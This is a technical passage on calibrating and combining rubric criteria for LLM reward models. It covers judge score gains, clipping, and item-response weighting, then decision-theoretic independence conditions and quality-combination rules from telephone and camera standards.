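Meeting a criterion with declared weight $w_k$ adds $w_k\Delta_k$ to the weighted sum on average, so the criterion's effective weight also depends on its gain $\Delta_k$. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains on PointRubric had a mean of 22.0 and a standard deviation of about 9.3. If two criteria have the same declared weight, one with a gain one standard deviation above the mean counts about two and a half times as much as one with a gain one standard deviation below it.

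Fan and colleagues then compare two outputs, *i* and *j*, where *i* meets more of the $K$ criteria. With equal weights, the difference between their rewards is exactly

$$R_i-R_j=\underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta(S_i-S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})}_{\text{gain imbalance}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}$$

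where $S$ is the number of criteria an output meets and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain. The base signal favours the output that meets more criteria. The other two terms can help or hurt it.

Suppose a judge has gains of 10 for accuracy, 4 for clarity and 4 for brevity, measured on a large set of outputs, and every baseline is 0. The average gain is 6. An answer that is only clear and brief should beat one that is only accurate, because it meets two criteria instead of one, but it loses with a total score of 8 against 10. Next, compare an accurate and clear answer with one that is only brief, and suppose the judge mistakenly gives the brief answer 6 for clarity instead of 0. The last column shows the difference after dividing each score by its criterion's gain.

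| Pair, better answer first | Base signal | Gain imbalance | Residual | Raw difference | Difference with equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and brief / accurate only | 2.00 | −2.67 | 0.00 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| Accurate and clear / brief only | 2.00 | 1.33 | −2.00 | 1.33 | −0.17 |

Equal gains fix the ranking of the first pair but make the ranking of the second pair wrong. Dividing by 4 reduces the clarity error from 6 to 1.5, which is still more than the one point the better answer earns for meeting one extra criterion. On the raw scale, the large gain on accuracy outweighed the error.

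The same thing seems to happen in the data. Fan and colleagues used the true labels to give every criterion a gain of 1, which a real training run couldn't do, and measured the share of response groups in which the reward ordered every pair correctly. With Mistral-7B as the judge, this share fell from 75.30% to 70.26% on PointRubric and from 14.87% to 12.39% on RubricHub-6, a harder dataset with 16 criteria and six responses per prompt. With the stronger judge Qwen3.6-27B, it fell from 84.89% to 79.14% on PointRubric and from 36.99% to 21.95% on RubricHub-6.

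Some of that fall may come from the procedure. Fan and colleagues estimated each gain within a single group of four or six responses, where one bad score can change it a lot. If the four answers in the example were such a group, the mistaken clarity score would cut the estimated gain for clarity from 4 to 1. And when every response in a group met a criterion, or none did, that criterion kept its raw score while the others shrank to a scale of about 0 to 1. Any noise in the raw scores would then dominate the reward. At least one criterion kept its raw score in 114 of 417 PointRubric groups and 444 of 565 RubricHub-6 groups. Probabilities already lie between 0 and 1, so the mismatch is smaller for them, and equalising their gains caused a fall of only 0.9 to 5.5 percentage points. The experiment does not show whether gains estimated once, on a large labelled sample, would also make the ranking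 worse.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, giving more weight to criteria that separate good outputs from bad ones more sharply. Item response theory, which test designers use to score exams, gives each criterion a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, and sets the probability that an output of quality $z$ passes at $\Phi(a_j(z-b_j))$. The reward is the value of $z$ that best fits the output's passes and failures, given a prior that most outputs are near average. Across four datasets, a policy trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on ordinary rubric points, though with only a single training run of each.

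Yazdani and colleagues separate how much a criterion should count from how informative its verdict is about quality. Their method assumes that every criterion indicates the same underlying quality, in which case it makes sense to trust the most informative ones. But a safety criterion that has little to do with the rest of a rubric will have low discrimination, so the method will give it little influence however much the designer cares about it.

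Neither approach removes errors that criteria share, such as halo, which build up in the total instead of partly cancelling.

### Clipping extreme scores

Fan and colleagues' own remedy, Dual-Center Clipping, needs no labels. It leaves the gains unequal but limits how much any one score can contribute. For each prompt, it pools the judge's scores for all responses and criteria and splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimizes the total distance between the scores and their cluster's median. It then raises any score below the lower median to that median, lowers any score above the upper median to that median, and averages the results to get the reward.

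In the four-answer example, the two medians are 0 and 4. Clipping protects against extremes by cutting each accuracy score of 10 to 4, so the clear and brief answer now beats the accurate one, as it should. But clipping can also lose information. Here it cuts the mistaken 6 for clarity to 4, so the second pair ends in a tie that the raw scores would have decided correctly.

The table gives the percentage of groups in which each method ranked every pair correctly, with equal weights.

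| Scores | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.30 | 14.87 | 84.89 | 36.99 |
| Yes/no verdicts | 31.41 | 2.30 | 62.83 | 17.17 |
| Probabilities | 74.58 | 13.45 | 85.13 | 36.11 |
| Clipped | 77.22 | 16.11 | 85.37 | 42.12 |

Yes/no verdicts do badly mostly because they produce many ties. Clipping beats raw scores in every column, but the improvement is two to eight groups in three of the four columns and 29 groups out of 565 in the last. Nearly all the benefit comes from limiting high scores. Clipping at both ends ranked 1,007 of 1,964 groups correctly across both datasets and both judges, and clipping only from above ranked 1,004.

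Where Fan and colleagues could compute every gain, they also checked which pairs were ranked incorrectly. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, raw scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the gain imbalance favoured the better response and 86.44% when it worked against it. Across both datasets and judges, clipping corrected 74 pairs and introduced errors in 35. Of the 74 corrected pairs, 58 were ones where the imbalance had worked against the better response.

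The effect on training was larger. Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. They then tested it on WritingBench, where a separate critic model scores writing from 10 to 100. The untrained model scored 43.32. Training on raw scores brought it to 45.83, on probabilities to 48.53 and on clipped scores to 52.24, averaged over three runs. The standard deviations between runs were below 0.5, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain these results. No human readers judged the writing, and no run used equalised gains, so the experiment doesn't show how equalising would affect training.

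### Equal, official and learned weights

If a criterion's effective weight is $w_k\Delta_k$, using the declared weights may not reproduce the declared priorities. Fan and colleagues tested this on 521 held-out PointRubric questions. They took the correct ranking from the official score, which gives hard criteria three times the weight of soft ones. They compared equal weights, the official 3:1 weights, and weights from a small network they had trained on other labelled questions to reproduce the official ranking. The figures are again percentages of groups in the right order.

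| Judge | Scores | Equal | Official | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Raw | 75.82 | 75.82 | 76.20 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes/no verdicts | 30.71 | 32.05 | 32.82 |
| Mistral-7B | Clipped | 80.23 | 79.85 | 81.65 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Raw | 81.57 | 80.81 | 81.38 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Yes/no verdicts | 56.81 | 58.54 | 62.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Clipped | 81.00 | 81.38 | 82.92 |

Fan and colleagues tried ten combinations of judge and scoring method. Although the official weights define the right answer, they did worse than equal weights in four combinations and no better in two. The learned weights beat equal weights in nine. Most of these differences are tiny, though. One question is worth 0.19 points, and apart from the yes/no verdicts, switching from equal to official weights never changed the total by more than five questions.

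Unequal gains are one reason the official weights help so little, and the design of PointRubric is probably another. Half of the six pairs in each group include the response that meets every criterion. If the verdicts are correct, any positive weights score that response at least as high as the other one, so these pairs are as uninformative about the weights as the one-sided comparisons in HUMAINE.

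All these ranking tests define the correct order by a sum, which is a plain count of criteria met in the main experiments and a 3:1 weighted count here. The value of meeting one criterion never depends on another, so the tests show how well calibration handles a noisy judge but can't reveal a failure caused by interaction. The example with three criteria has the same limit, since the clear and brief answer "should" beat the accurate one only because it meets two criteria instead of one. A reader who thinks clarity makes a mistake more dangerous would say that the raw scores ranked the two answers correctly.

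## The conditions under which separate calibration is enough

A weighted sum can match the intended objective only if people's preferences have a particular structure. Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) points out that most procedures for rating people or products on several criteria depend on some form of independence, often implicitly. Over the next decade, decision theorists worked out several kinds of independence, which combination rule each one justifies, and which questions people can then answer about one criterion at a time.

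### Preferential independence

A group of criteria is preferentially independent of the others if people rank outputs that differ only on that group in the same order, whatever levels the other criteria are held at. Clarity does not meet this condition for the reader described earlier who dislikes fluent mistakes. Accuracy is preferentially independent of clarity because this reader always prefers the accurate answer when two answers are equally clear.

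Checking criteria one at a time can miss a failure of preferential independence. In Labreuche's example of students' marks, a higher mark in statistics may always be better, and so may a higher mark in languages, but which combination of the two is preferred depends on the mathematics mark. Rules that can represent this kind of preference, such as the Choquet integral, weight groups of criteria as well as single ones.

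Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, uses an equivalent condition that covers every group at once. If two answers are equally brief, changing both to another shared level of brevity must not change the preference between them. The same must hold for every criterion and every pair of outputs that match on it.

If at least three criteria matter, this condition is nearly all that a sum requires. In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, first published in 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu proved that there are then criterion scores $v_i$ such that people prefer output $x$ to output $y$ exactly when

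$$\sum_i v_i(x_i) > \sum_i v_i(y_i)$$

The theorem also requires that people can rank all the outputs consistently, that the criteria vary continuously, and that tiny changes to an output never make its rank jump. The scores are unique except for the choice of each criterion's zero point and of a single unit shared by all the criteria. Wakker extends the result by dropping one of Debreu's technical conditions.

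The theorem guarantees that suitable scores exist, but not that testing each criterion alone will find them. To build a suitable scale for accuracy, a team can choose a fixed step in clarity and find the gain in accuracy that exactly offsets losing it. From the new accuracy level, the team then finds the next gain that offsets the same loss, and so on. The resulting accuracy levels are equally spaced in worth, but finding each one requires comparing accuracy with clarity. A scale in just-noticeable differences would agree with this one only if each noticeable gain in accuracy were worth the same amount of clarity.

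### The double cancellation test

With only two criteria, preferential independence isn't enough to justify a sum. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey gave a sufficient set of conditions in 1964, in their theory of conjoint measurement. They wanted to show that a quality can be measurable even if amounts of it can't be laid end to end like lengths. Their main extra condition is double cancellation.

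The table below ranks nine invented answers from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).

| | Low clarity | Medium clarity | High clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium accuracy | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| High accuracy | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so improving either criterion alone always raises an answer's rank. Yet no scores for the three levels of accuracy and the three levels of clarity can produce this ranking by addition. If the ranking came from a sum, going from low to medium would be worth more on clarity than on accuracy, because the answer with low accuracy and medium clarity (3) beats the one with medium accuracy and low clarity (2). Going from medium to high would also be worth more on clarity, because the answer with medium accuracy and high clarity (8) beats the one with high accuracy and medium clarity (7). Going from low to high would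 then be worth more on clarity too, so the answer with low accuracy and high clarity should beat the one with high accuracy and low clarity, but it ranks lower in the table (4 against 5).

Luce and Tukey proved that additive scores exist if a ranking satisfies preferential independence, double cancellation and two technical conditions, solvability and the Archimedean condition. Solvability means roughly that a change in one criterion can always match a change in the other. The Archimedean condition rules out differences that are infinitely large compared with others. Wakker shows that in the continuous setting of Debreu's theorem, the Thomsen condition, a version of double cancellation that uses only ties, is enough.

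Separate calibration is enough for some criteria that appear to interact. For example, if worth is accuracy times clarity, and both run from 1 to 3, an extra point of clarity adds 1 at the lowest accuracy and 3 at the highest. But the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding the logarithms of the two scores ranks all nine combinations correctly.

### Utility independence and the multiplicative form

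Ranking outputs in the right order isn't always enough for training, because a policy produces different outputs with different probabilities and training raises its average reward. Suppose two schemes rank three outputs in the same order, but one gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and the other gives them 0, 2 and 3. A policy that produces the worst and best outputs equally often averages 1.5 under both schemes. A policy that always produces the middle output earns 1 under the first scheme and 2 under the second, so which policy earns more depends on the scheme.

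To score a medium level of accuracy, decision theorists fix the clarity of the answer and ask a person for the probability $p$ at which they would be indifferent between getting medium accuracy for certain and a gamble that gives the best accuracy with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. This $p$ is the utility of medium accuracy, on a scale from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. Accuracy is utility independent of clarity if $p$ is the same at every level of clarity. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, reached this idea by generalising a narrower condition about people's aversion to risk.

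If accuracy and clarity are each utility independent of the other, the utility of the whole output must have the form

$$u = k_1u_1+k_2u_2+Kk_1k_2u_1u_2$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the utilities of the two criteria, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are their weights, and $K$ measures the interaction. Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) gives the general version for $n$ criteria:

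$$1+Ku=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+Kk_iu_i), \qquad 1+K=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+Kk_i)$$

The weights determine $K$ through the second equation. If the weights sum to 1, $K$ is 0 and the rule is an ordinary weighted sum. If they sum to less than 1, $K$ is positive and the criteria reinforce each other. If they sum to more than 1, $K$ lies between −1 and 0, and a good level on one criterion makes the others matter less.

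Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) shows that with $n \geq 3$ criteria, a team can check $n$ assumptions instead of checking every group of criteria. Each assumption involves only trade-offs between two criteria or gambles on one. In one such set, the first criterion is utility independent of the rest, and each of the $n-1$ pairs containing it is preferentially independent of the other criteria.

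The team can get the utilities $u_i$ from questions about single criteria, but it needs questions about whole outputs to get the weights. To find $k_1$, the team describes an output with the best accuracy and the worst clarity, and a gamble between an output that is best on both criteria and one that is worst on both. It then asks what probability of getting the best output would make the gamble as good as the first output, and that probability is $k_1$. Testing for utility independence also involves both criteria, because the team has to repeat a single-criterion question with the other criterion at a different level and see whether the answer changes.

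### Two outputs that the weighted sum puts in the wrong order

Suppose people give an accurate but unclear answer a utility of 0.5, and a clear but inaccurate one 0.3. The weights sum to 0.8, so the criteria interact. Solving $1+K=(1+0.5K)(1+0.3K)$ gives $K\approx1.33$, and the rule becomes

$$u=0.5u_1+0.3u_2+0.2u_1u_2$$

If a team had assumed a sum, it would rescale the weights to 0.625 and 0.375 so that they add up to 1. The table compares the two rules on four outputs. The last column shows another sum, with more weight on clarity.

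| Output | Accuracy | Clarity | Multiplicative rule | Sum, 0.625 and 0.375 | Sum, 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.640 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.636 | 0.675 | 0.690 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.338 | 0.388 | 0.425 |
| D | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.450 |

The multiplicative rule ranks B above A, but the rescaled sum ranks A above B. Both use the same single-criterion scores, which contain no errors. The sum gets the order wrong because it overrates outputs that are strong on one criterion and weak on another. For example, it gives an accurate but unclear answer 0.625, when people gave it 0.5.

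Moving weight to clarity corrects that pair but wrongly puts D above C. No fixed weights on these scores get both pairs right, because a sum ranks B above A only if the weight on accuracy is below 0.6, and C above D only if that weight is above 0.6.

A sum of differently curved scores could put all four outputs in the right order. Taking logarithms of the general formula gives $\ln(1+Ku)=\sum_i\ln(1+Kk_iu_i)$, so adding $\ln(1+0.667u_1)$ and $\ln(1+0.4u_2)$ ranks them correctly. But the team can't know how to curve the scores until it knows $K$, which comes from judgements of whole outputs. And although the curved sum ranks individual outputs correctly, its average over a policy's outputs can still favour the wrong policy.

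The multiplicative form requires bounded scores. Fishburn and Keeney's *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (1975) shows that if utility has no upper or lower bound, either the rule is additive or some preferences reverse. In the example, each extra unit of clarity is worth $0.3+0.2u_1$, which is negative when the accuracy score is below −1.5. The rule then rewards answers for being less clear, though nobody expressed such a preference. Bradley–Terry scores are unbounded, so using them unchanged in this formula can cause this reversal.

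### Where correlation comes in

These conditions concern preferences between possible outputs, not how often each output occurs, so a correlation between criterion scores can't violate them. For example, in both the balanced and skewed batches of invented answers described earlier, half the answers are accurate and half are clear. For the reader to whom clarity always adds 1, the average worth of an answer is 1.5 in both batches. For the reader who dislikes fluent mistakes, it is 1.0 in the balanced batch, where accuracy and clarity are uncorrelated, and 1.4 in the skewed batch, where they are correlated.

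The difference between these readers is what decision theorists call additive independence. Criteria are additively independent if people care only about how often each level of each criterion occurs, not about which levels occur together. For example, one policy might produce perfect answers half the time and useless ones otherwise, while another alternates between answers that are accurate but unclear and answers that are clear but inaccurate. Both policies meet each criterion half the time, so they are equally good under additive independence. Under the multiplicative rule above, the first averages 0.5 and the second 0.4.

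For two criteria, the average utility of a batch is

$$E[u]=k_1E[u_1]+k_2E[u_2]+Kk_1k_2\big(E[u_1]E[u_2]+\mathrm{Cov}(u_1,u_2)\big)$$

The covariance affects the average only if $K$ isn't 0, and in that case the product term remains even when the covariance is 0. A table of correlations therefore contains no information about $K$, and removing the correlation from the scores doesn't remove the interaction.

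### Small groups of criteria

A team may suspect that a few criteria interact without wanting to model all of them jointly. Generalised additive independence (GAI), another idea of Fishburn's, covers this case. The utility of an output is a sum over groups of criteria, and the groups may overlap:

$$u(x)=u_1(x_{I_1})+\dots+u_m(x_{I_m})$$

Here $x_{I_j}$ is the part of the output that concerns group $j$. Accuracy and clarity might form one group, clarity and brevity another, and tone a third. The sum is valid exactly when people are indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to every combination of levels within each group.

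Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) explain in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* that overlapping groups make separate calibration harder. Suppose the accuracy-and-clarity group scores accurate answers at 10 if they are unclear and 5 if they are clear. Subtracting 5 from this group's scores for all unclear answers and adding 5 for all clear ones reverses that order, but making the opposite changes in the clarity-and-brevity group keeps every output's total the same. A group's scores therefore don't show which combination people prefer unless the team also decides how to divide the value of clarity between the two groups.

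Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by choosing a default output and measuring the utility of other outputs relative to it. Suppose the default is a long, inaccurate, unclear answer with a utility of 0. If accuracy and brevity don't interact directly, the utility of an accurate, clear and brief answer can be calculated from the utilities of three other answers. If an answer that is accurate and clear but long has a utility of 0.7, one that is clear and brief but inaccurate has 0.4, and one that is only clear has 0.1, then an answer with all three qualities has a utility of 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.0. Subtracting 0.1 avoids counting the utility of clarity twice.

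Most of the questions can then involve only one group of criteria. To calibrate accuracy and clarity, the team fixes brevity at its default level, because brevity shares a group with clarity. The team then asks people to compare combinations of accuracy and clarity with gambles between the best and the worst combination. The questions don't need to mention tone, since tone can't affect the answers if the model is right. The answers put each group on its own scale from 0 to 1.

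Local answers can't show how much one group's scale is worth relative to another's. To determine that, people have to judge whole outputs in which one group is at its best or worst level and everything else is at its default level. With $m$ groups this takes $2m$ global questions, or $m$ if the default is the worst possible output. An additive model with $m$ separate criteria needs the same number.

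Braziunas and Boutilier tested the scheme on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and nearly 62 billion possible configurations. The model has 378 parameters and 13 groups of at most five attributes each. The program asked yes-or-no questions about local combinations, each time choosing the question it expected to improve the decision most. Within 50 questions, it cut the loss from recommending a car other than the best one by at least half, while randomly chosen questions cut it by at most 20% after 100. The program already knew the best and worst values for each group, so this result covers only the local part of the work.

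Their follow-up, *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012), adds global questions. It measures progress by regret, the most a user could lose by accepting the current recommendation, given the answers so far. On the car-rental problem, most strategies, including those with only local questions, reduced regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Only strategies with global questions reduced regret to zero.

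In both studies, simulated users answered without mistakes, and Braziunas and Boutilier gave the program the correct groups in advance. They leave finding the groups and testing the method on people to future work. A team with a new rubric would have to do both. If the team fails to group two criteria that interact, the local questions won't reveal the mistake, because people answer questions about one criterion with the other unspecified or fixed.

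### How many judgements each assumption saves

The table shows how many questions are needed for ten criteria with five levels each, when the worst output is scored 0 and the best is scored 1. These counts hold if people answer each question once, with an exact number.

| Assumption | Questions within a criterion or group | Questions about whole outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No independence | 0 | 9,765,623 |
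| Each criterion alone is utility independent of the rest | 30 | 1,022 |
| Multiplicative form | 30 | 10 |
| Five separate pairs that may interact internally | 115 | 4 |
| Weighted sum | 30 | 9 |

The second row requires many questions because every subset of criteria can have its own interaction term. The multiplicative form replaces these terms with a single number, $K$, so it needs only one more question than a sum. But with one $K$, every pair of criteria must interact in the same direction, so the form doesn't fit a rubric on which clarity reinforces accuracy while detail partly substitutes for examples.

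The weights in a weighted sum must add up to 1, so with ten criteria, nine weights determine the tenth. Asking for the tenth anyway tests additivity with only one extra question. In the two-criterion example, the second question reveals the interaction, because 0.5 and 0.3 don't add up to 1.

In practice, a team needs more answers than this. Most raters can't state an exact probability, and narrowing one down to an interval of 0.03 takes about five choices. Because answers are noisy, each question also needs several raters. Braziunas and Boutilier cite earlier research indicating that people can compare outputs on no more than five or six criteria at a time, so answers to even the nine or ten global questions for this rubric may be unreliable.

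### Ranges, splits and weak tests

A criterion's weight measures how much it is worth to go from the worst level to the best, so the weight has to change when those levels change. Suppose the right weights for a sum are 0.625 for accuracy and 0.375 for clarity, and the team then moves to a set of outputs that cover only the upper half of the old clarity range. If it rescales that half to run from 0 to 1, the full range of clarity is worth half as much as before, and the ratio of the weights should go from 5:3 to 10:3. A rater who thinks only that accuracy matters somewhat more than clarity may repeat the old ratio, and every gain in clarity will then count double. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) reports an experiment in which people adjusted their weights too little when the range changed.

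Decision analysts reply that questions about importance in general have no definite answer and that nobody should ask them. They use swing weighting instead. Raters see the actual worst and best outputs on each criterion, judge which improvement from worst to best is worth most, and compare the others with it. This shows raters the range, but they may still not take full account of it.

Weights also depend on how the designer divides up the criteria. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (1988) that people give more total weight to an objective when it appears as several detailed attributes. A rubric with equal weights has the same problem, since replacing "accurate" with separate lines for dates, people and places triples the weight of accuracy. A common remedy is to have raters first weigh accuracy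 as a whole against clarity, then divide accuracy's weight among the detailed lines.

Gambles also introduce a bias, because people tend to overvalue outcomes that are certain (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979). When a rater compares a certain output with a gamble, this bias raises the probability at which the two seem equal, which raises the weights. If it added 0.1 to each weight in the two-criterion example, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the criteria would seem not to interact.

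The independence tests can miss a great deal. With nine outputs on a three-by-three grid, 42 strict rankings respect both criteria, and 36 of them pass double cancellation, so one picked at random would pass 86% of the time. Finer grids are harder to pass by luck, but they require more judgements. Wakker notes that the exact conditions for additivity on finite sets form an infinite sequence, with no straightforward way to test them all. An algorithm can check whether any additive scores fit a particular set of rankings, but one inconsistent rater can make a truly additive preference fail this check.

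Statistical tests allow for such noise but need many judges. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer to another when both are accurate, and only 50% do when both are inaccurate. With 30 judges in each condition, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. Raising the detection rate to 80% takes about 385 judges per condition. Testing every pair of ten criteria at this size would take about 35,000 judgements. Factorial listening tests in speech research, which vary noise and distortion together, keep the number of criteria small.

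Practitioners' main defence is that a model can be useful even if its assumptions are only roughly true. Keeney's *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971) already discusses the method as an approximation for cases where independence fails. The two-criterion example partly supports this defence. If the team tests the nine outputs with accuracy and clarity at 0, 0.5 or 1, the weighted sum puts all 36 pairs in the right order, and its score for an output is never off by more than 0.125. But the example also shows how a joint test can miss an error, since A and B fall between the levels tested.

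How much the approximation matters depends on what the team uses it for. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* applies the method to a six-attribute decision about developing Mexico City's airport. For a choice like that, analysts can go back to the decision makers about any pair of plans that the model ranks closely. During training, a reward ranks thousands of outputs and nobody checks the close rankings, and GRPO can turn a small difference in reward into a full-sized update.

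A team can also change the criteria instead of the formula. If clarity is harmful only when an answer is wrong, the team can replace "clear" with "clear about what is correct" and add a separate criterion for errors likely to mislead. An answer's worth may then be close to additive in the new criteria. But whoever rates clarity now has to know which claims are true, so the team can no longer have a fact-checker rate accuracy and an ordinary reader rate clarity.

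## Joint tests in speech and image quality research

Telephone and camera engineers were calibrating quality criteria separately long before anyone trained language models on rewards. A tester can add a known amount of noise to a recording, leave everything else unchanged, and ask listeners how much worse it sounds. After doing the same with distortion, the tester can add both together and check whether the ratings match a prediction from the separate tests. Making a text slightly less clear without changing anything else is much harder, so speech and image research offers unusually direct evidence on whether separate calibration works.

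### The E-model

The E-model predicts how users will rate a telephone connection, so that engineers can plan a network before building it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes it as Recommendation G.107. ITU's *E-model Tutorial* gives the formula:

$$R=R_o-I_s-I_d-I_{e,\text{eff}}+A$$

The rating $R$ runs from 0 to 100. The model starts with $R_o$, which depends on how loud the speech is relative to noise. It then subtracts $I_s$ for problems that occur with the voice, such as excessive loudness, $I_d$ for delay and echo, and $I_{e,\text{eff}}$ for speech compression and lost data packets. With ITU's default settings, $R$ is 93.2. The last term, $A$, explicitly compensates for worse sound by adding up to 20 points for mobile phones and satellite links, because people accept worse sound in exchange for convenience.

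Impairments can still interact within a term. For packets lost at random, G.107 uses

$$I_{e,\text{eff}}=I_e+(95-I_e)\,\frac{P}{P+B}$$

where $I_e$ is the impairment from compression alone, $P$ is the percentage of packets lost, and $B$ measures how well the compression method copes with losses. If $P$ is 2 and $B$ is 8, the fraction is 0.2. Packet loss then costs 19 points when compression alone costs nothing, but only 15 when compression already costs 20. This is close to the generalised additive independence described earlier, with interactions inside groups and a sum across them.

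The terms add up on the $R$ scale, but not on the 1-to-5 scale that listeners use. G.107 converts $R$ into a predicted average rating, the mean opinion score (MOS):

$$\text{MOS}=1+0.035R+7\times10^{-6}\,R(R-60)(100-R)$$

Suppose noise and echo each subtract 20 points on the model's scale. Either one alone lowers the average rating from 4.41 to 3.74, a loss of 0.67. Adding the other lowers it to 2.74, a further loss of 1.00. An analyst who looked only at the ratings would conclude that each impairment makes the other worse, even though their effects simply add in the model, so whether two impairments interact in this sense depends on the scale.

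ITU derived the model from a large number of listening tests, but it warns that predictions may be inaccurate for impairments whose effects aren't additive. In an annex to the 2015 edition of G.107, ITU lists reasons for caution, including that few researchers had tested additivity for compressed speech combined with other impairments such as room noise. ITU also gives a valid range for each parameter, such as delays of up to 500 milliseconds and packet losses of up to 20%, but a connection can be inside every range and still combine impairments that nobody has tested together. The 2023 version for speech with a wider frequency range keeps the same impairment terms and therefore the same structure.

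### Keelan's rule for combining losses

Adding losses can exaggerate the damage when an image has several faults, while counting only the worst fault ignores the others. Brian Keelan's *Handbook of Image Quality* (2002) uses a rule that lies between the two:

$$\Delta Q=\Big(\sum_i \Delta Q_i^{\,n}\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here $\Delta Q_i$ is the quality lost to fault *i*, in just-noticeable differences (JNDs). Two losses of 6 JND combine to 12 if $n$ is 1 and to 8.5 if $n$ is 2. As $n$ approaches infinity, the result approaches 6, because only the largest loss counts.

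Keelan's exponent depends on the largest single loss, $\Delta Q_{\max}$. Fry, Triantaphillidou and colleagues (2019), in *Scene-and-Process-Dependent Spatial Image Quality Metrics*, give it as

$$n=1+2\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta Q_{\max}}{16.9}\right)$$

As the hyperbolic tangent rises from 0 towards 1, the exponent rises from 1 towards 3. The combined loss is therefore nearly the sum of the individual losses when they are small, but as they grow, the largest losses increasingly determine the total and the others add less to it.

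| Two equal losses of | Exponent | Combined loss | Share of the simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 JND | 1.12 | 1.9 JND | 93% |
| 6 JND | 1.68 | 9.1 JND | 76% |
| 20 JND | 2.66 | 26.0 JND | 65% |

If an image loses 20 JND to blur and 5 JND to noise, the combined loss is 20.2 JND. Removing the noise gains only 0.2 JND, although it would gain 5 JND in an image with no other fault.

If the exponent were fixed, ranking images by $\Delta Q$ would give the same order as ranking them by $\sum_i\Delta Q_i^n$, so separately calibrated scores would be enough once the team knew what power to raise them to. Because the exponent changes, the trade-off between blur and noise depends on colour, which violates preferential independence. Suppose one image loses 6 JND to blur and 6 to noise, and another loses 8.5 to blur alone. The second is better, with a total loss of 8.5 against 9.1. If both also lose 20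 JND to bad colour, the totals become 20.75 for the second and 20.60 for the first, and the order reverses. The reversal is small, and a few dozen observers would probably miss it.

Keelan's formula also requires measurements of how much each fault reduces overall quality, not how visible it is. Oh, Triantaphillidou and Jacobson (2009), in *Perceptual image attribute scales derived from overall image quality assessments*, varied blur, noise and contrast together in 32 photographs and had 14 observers judge overall quality. One JND of added blur or noise reduced quality more than one JND of contrast change, so using visibility JNDs in the formula would overrate contrast. Blur ranged over the whole quality scale, but the changes in noise and contrast were too small to show what happens at its lower end.

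The best exponent depends on the unit as well. In an experiment on digitally coded colour images, an exponent of about 2 described combinations of small impairments (blur, patchiness and faded colour), whereas Keelan's formula uses an exponent near 1 for small losses. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiment used impairment ratings and Keelan's formula uses JNDs. If ratings rise with the square root of the JND loss, for example, adding JND losses is the same as combining the ratings with an exponent of 2.

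### Camera standards

Camera makers have built Keelan's approach into a standard. *Development of the I3A CPIQ spatial metrics* (Baxter, Cao and colleagues, 2012), by engineers from four companies, describes measurements of sharpness, texture and noise for phone cameras, each with a formula that converts it into a JND loss. For texture, the loss is 20.4 − 21.5*Q* when the measured texture score *Q* is 0.95 or less, and zero above that, so a camera with a score of 0.6 loses 7.5 JND. The developers fitted this line to ratings of photographs with known amounts of noise reduction.

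Baxter and colleagues propose a simplified version of Keelan's rule with one exponent, because a single very bad attribute should ruin the total even if everything else is excellent. They add that the rule requires independent measurements, and sharpness and texture may not be independent. In bright light the two can give almost the same result, but in dim light noise reduction may smear fine texture and leave strong edges sharp. If both measurements include the same 6 JND of blur, Keelan's full rule gives a loss of 9.1 JND when the true loss is 6. The definitions of sharpness and texture overlap, as those of correctness and completeness do in the HelpSteer guidelines, and no exponent corrects for this under all lighting.

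The standard, IEEE 1858, covers seven attributes. Jin, Phillips and colleagues tested it on nine smartphones of varying quality in *Towards the Development of the IEEE P1858 CPIQ Standard* (2017). They measured the phones in a laboratory at several light levels, and observers judged real photographs by comparing them in pairs and against a scale of reference images. The laboratory measurements correlated highly with perceived quality.

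That result supports the standard for phones like these, but it is a weak test of the combination rule. In *Cell Phone Camera “Rankings”!*, Wueller calculated quality losses for nine phones of the same period. None lost any quality to geometric distortion or misaligned colours, and most of the differences came from noise and texture. Ratings of phones with no loss from two attributes can't show how those attributes combine with others.

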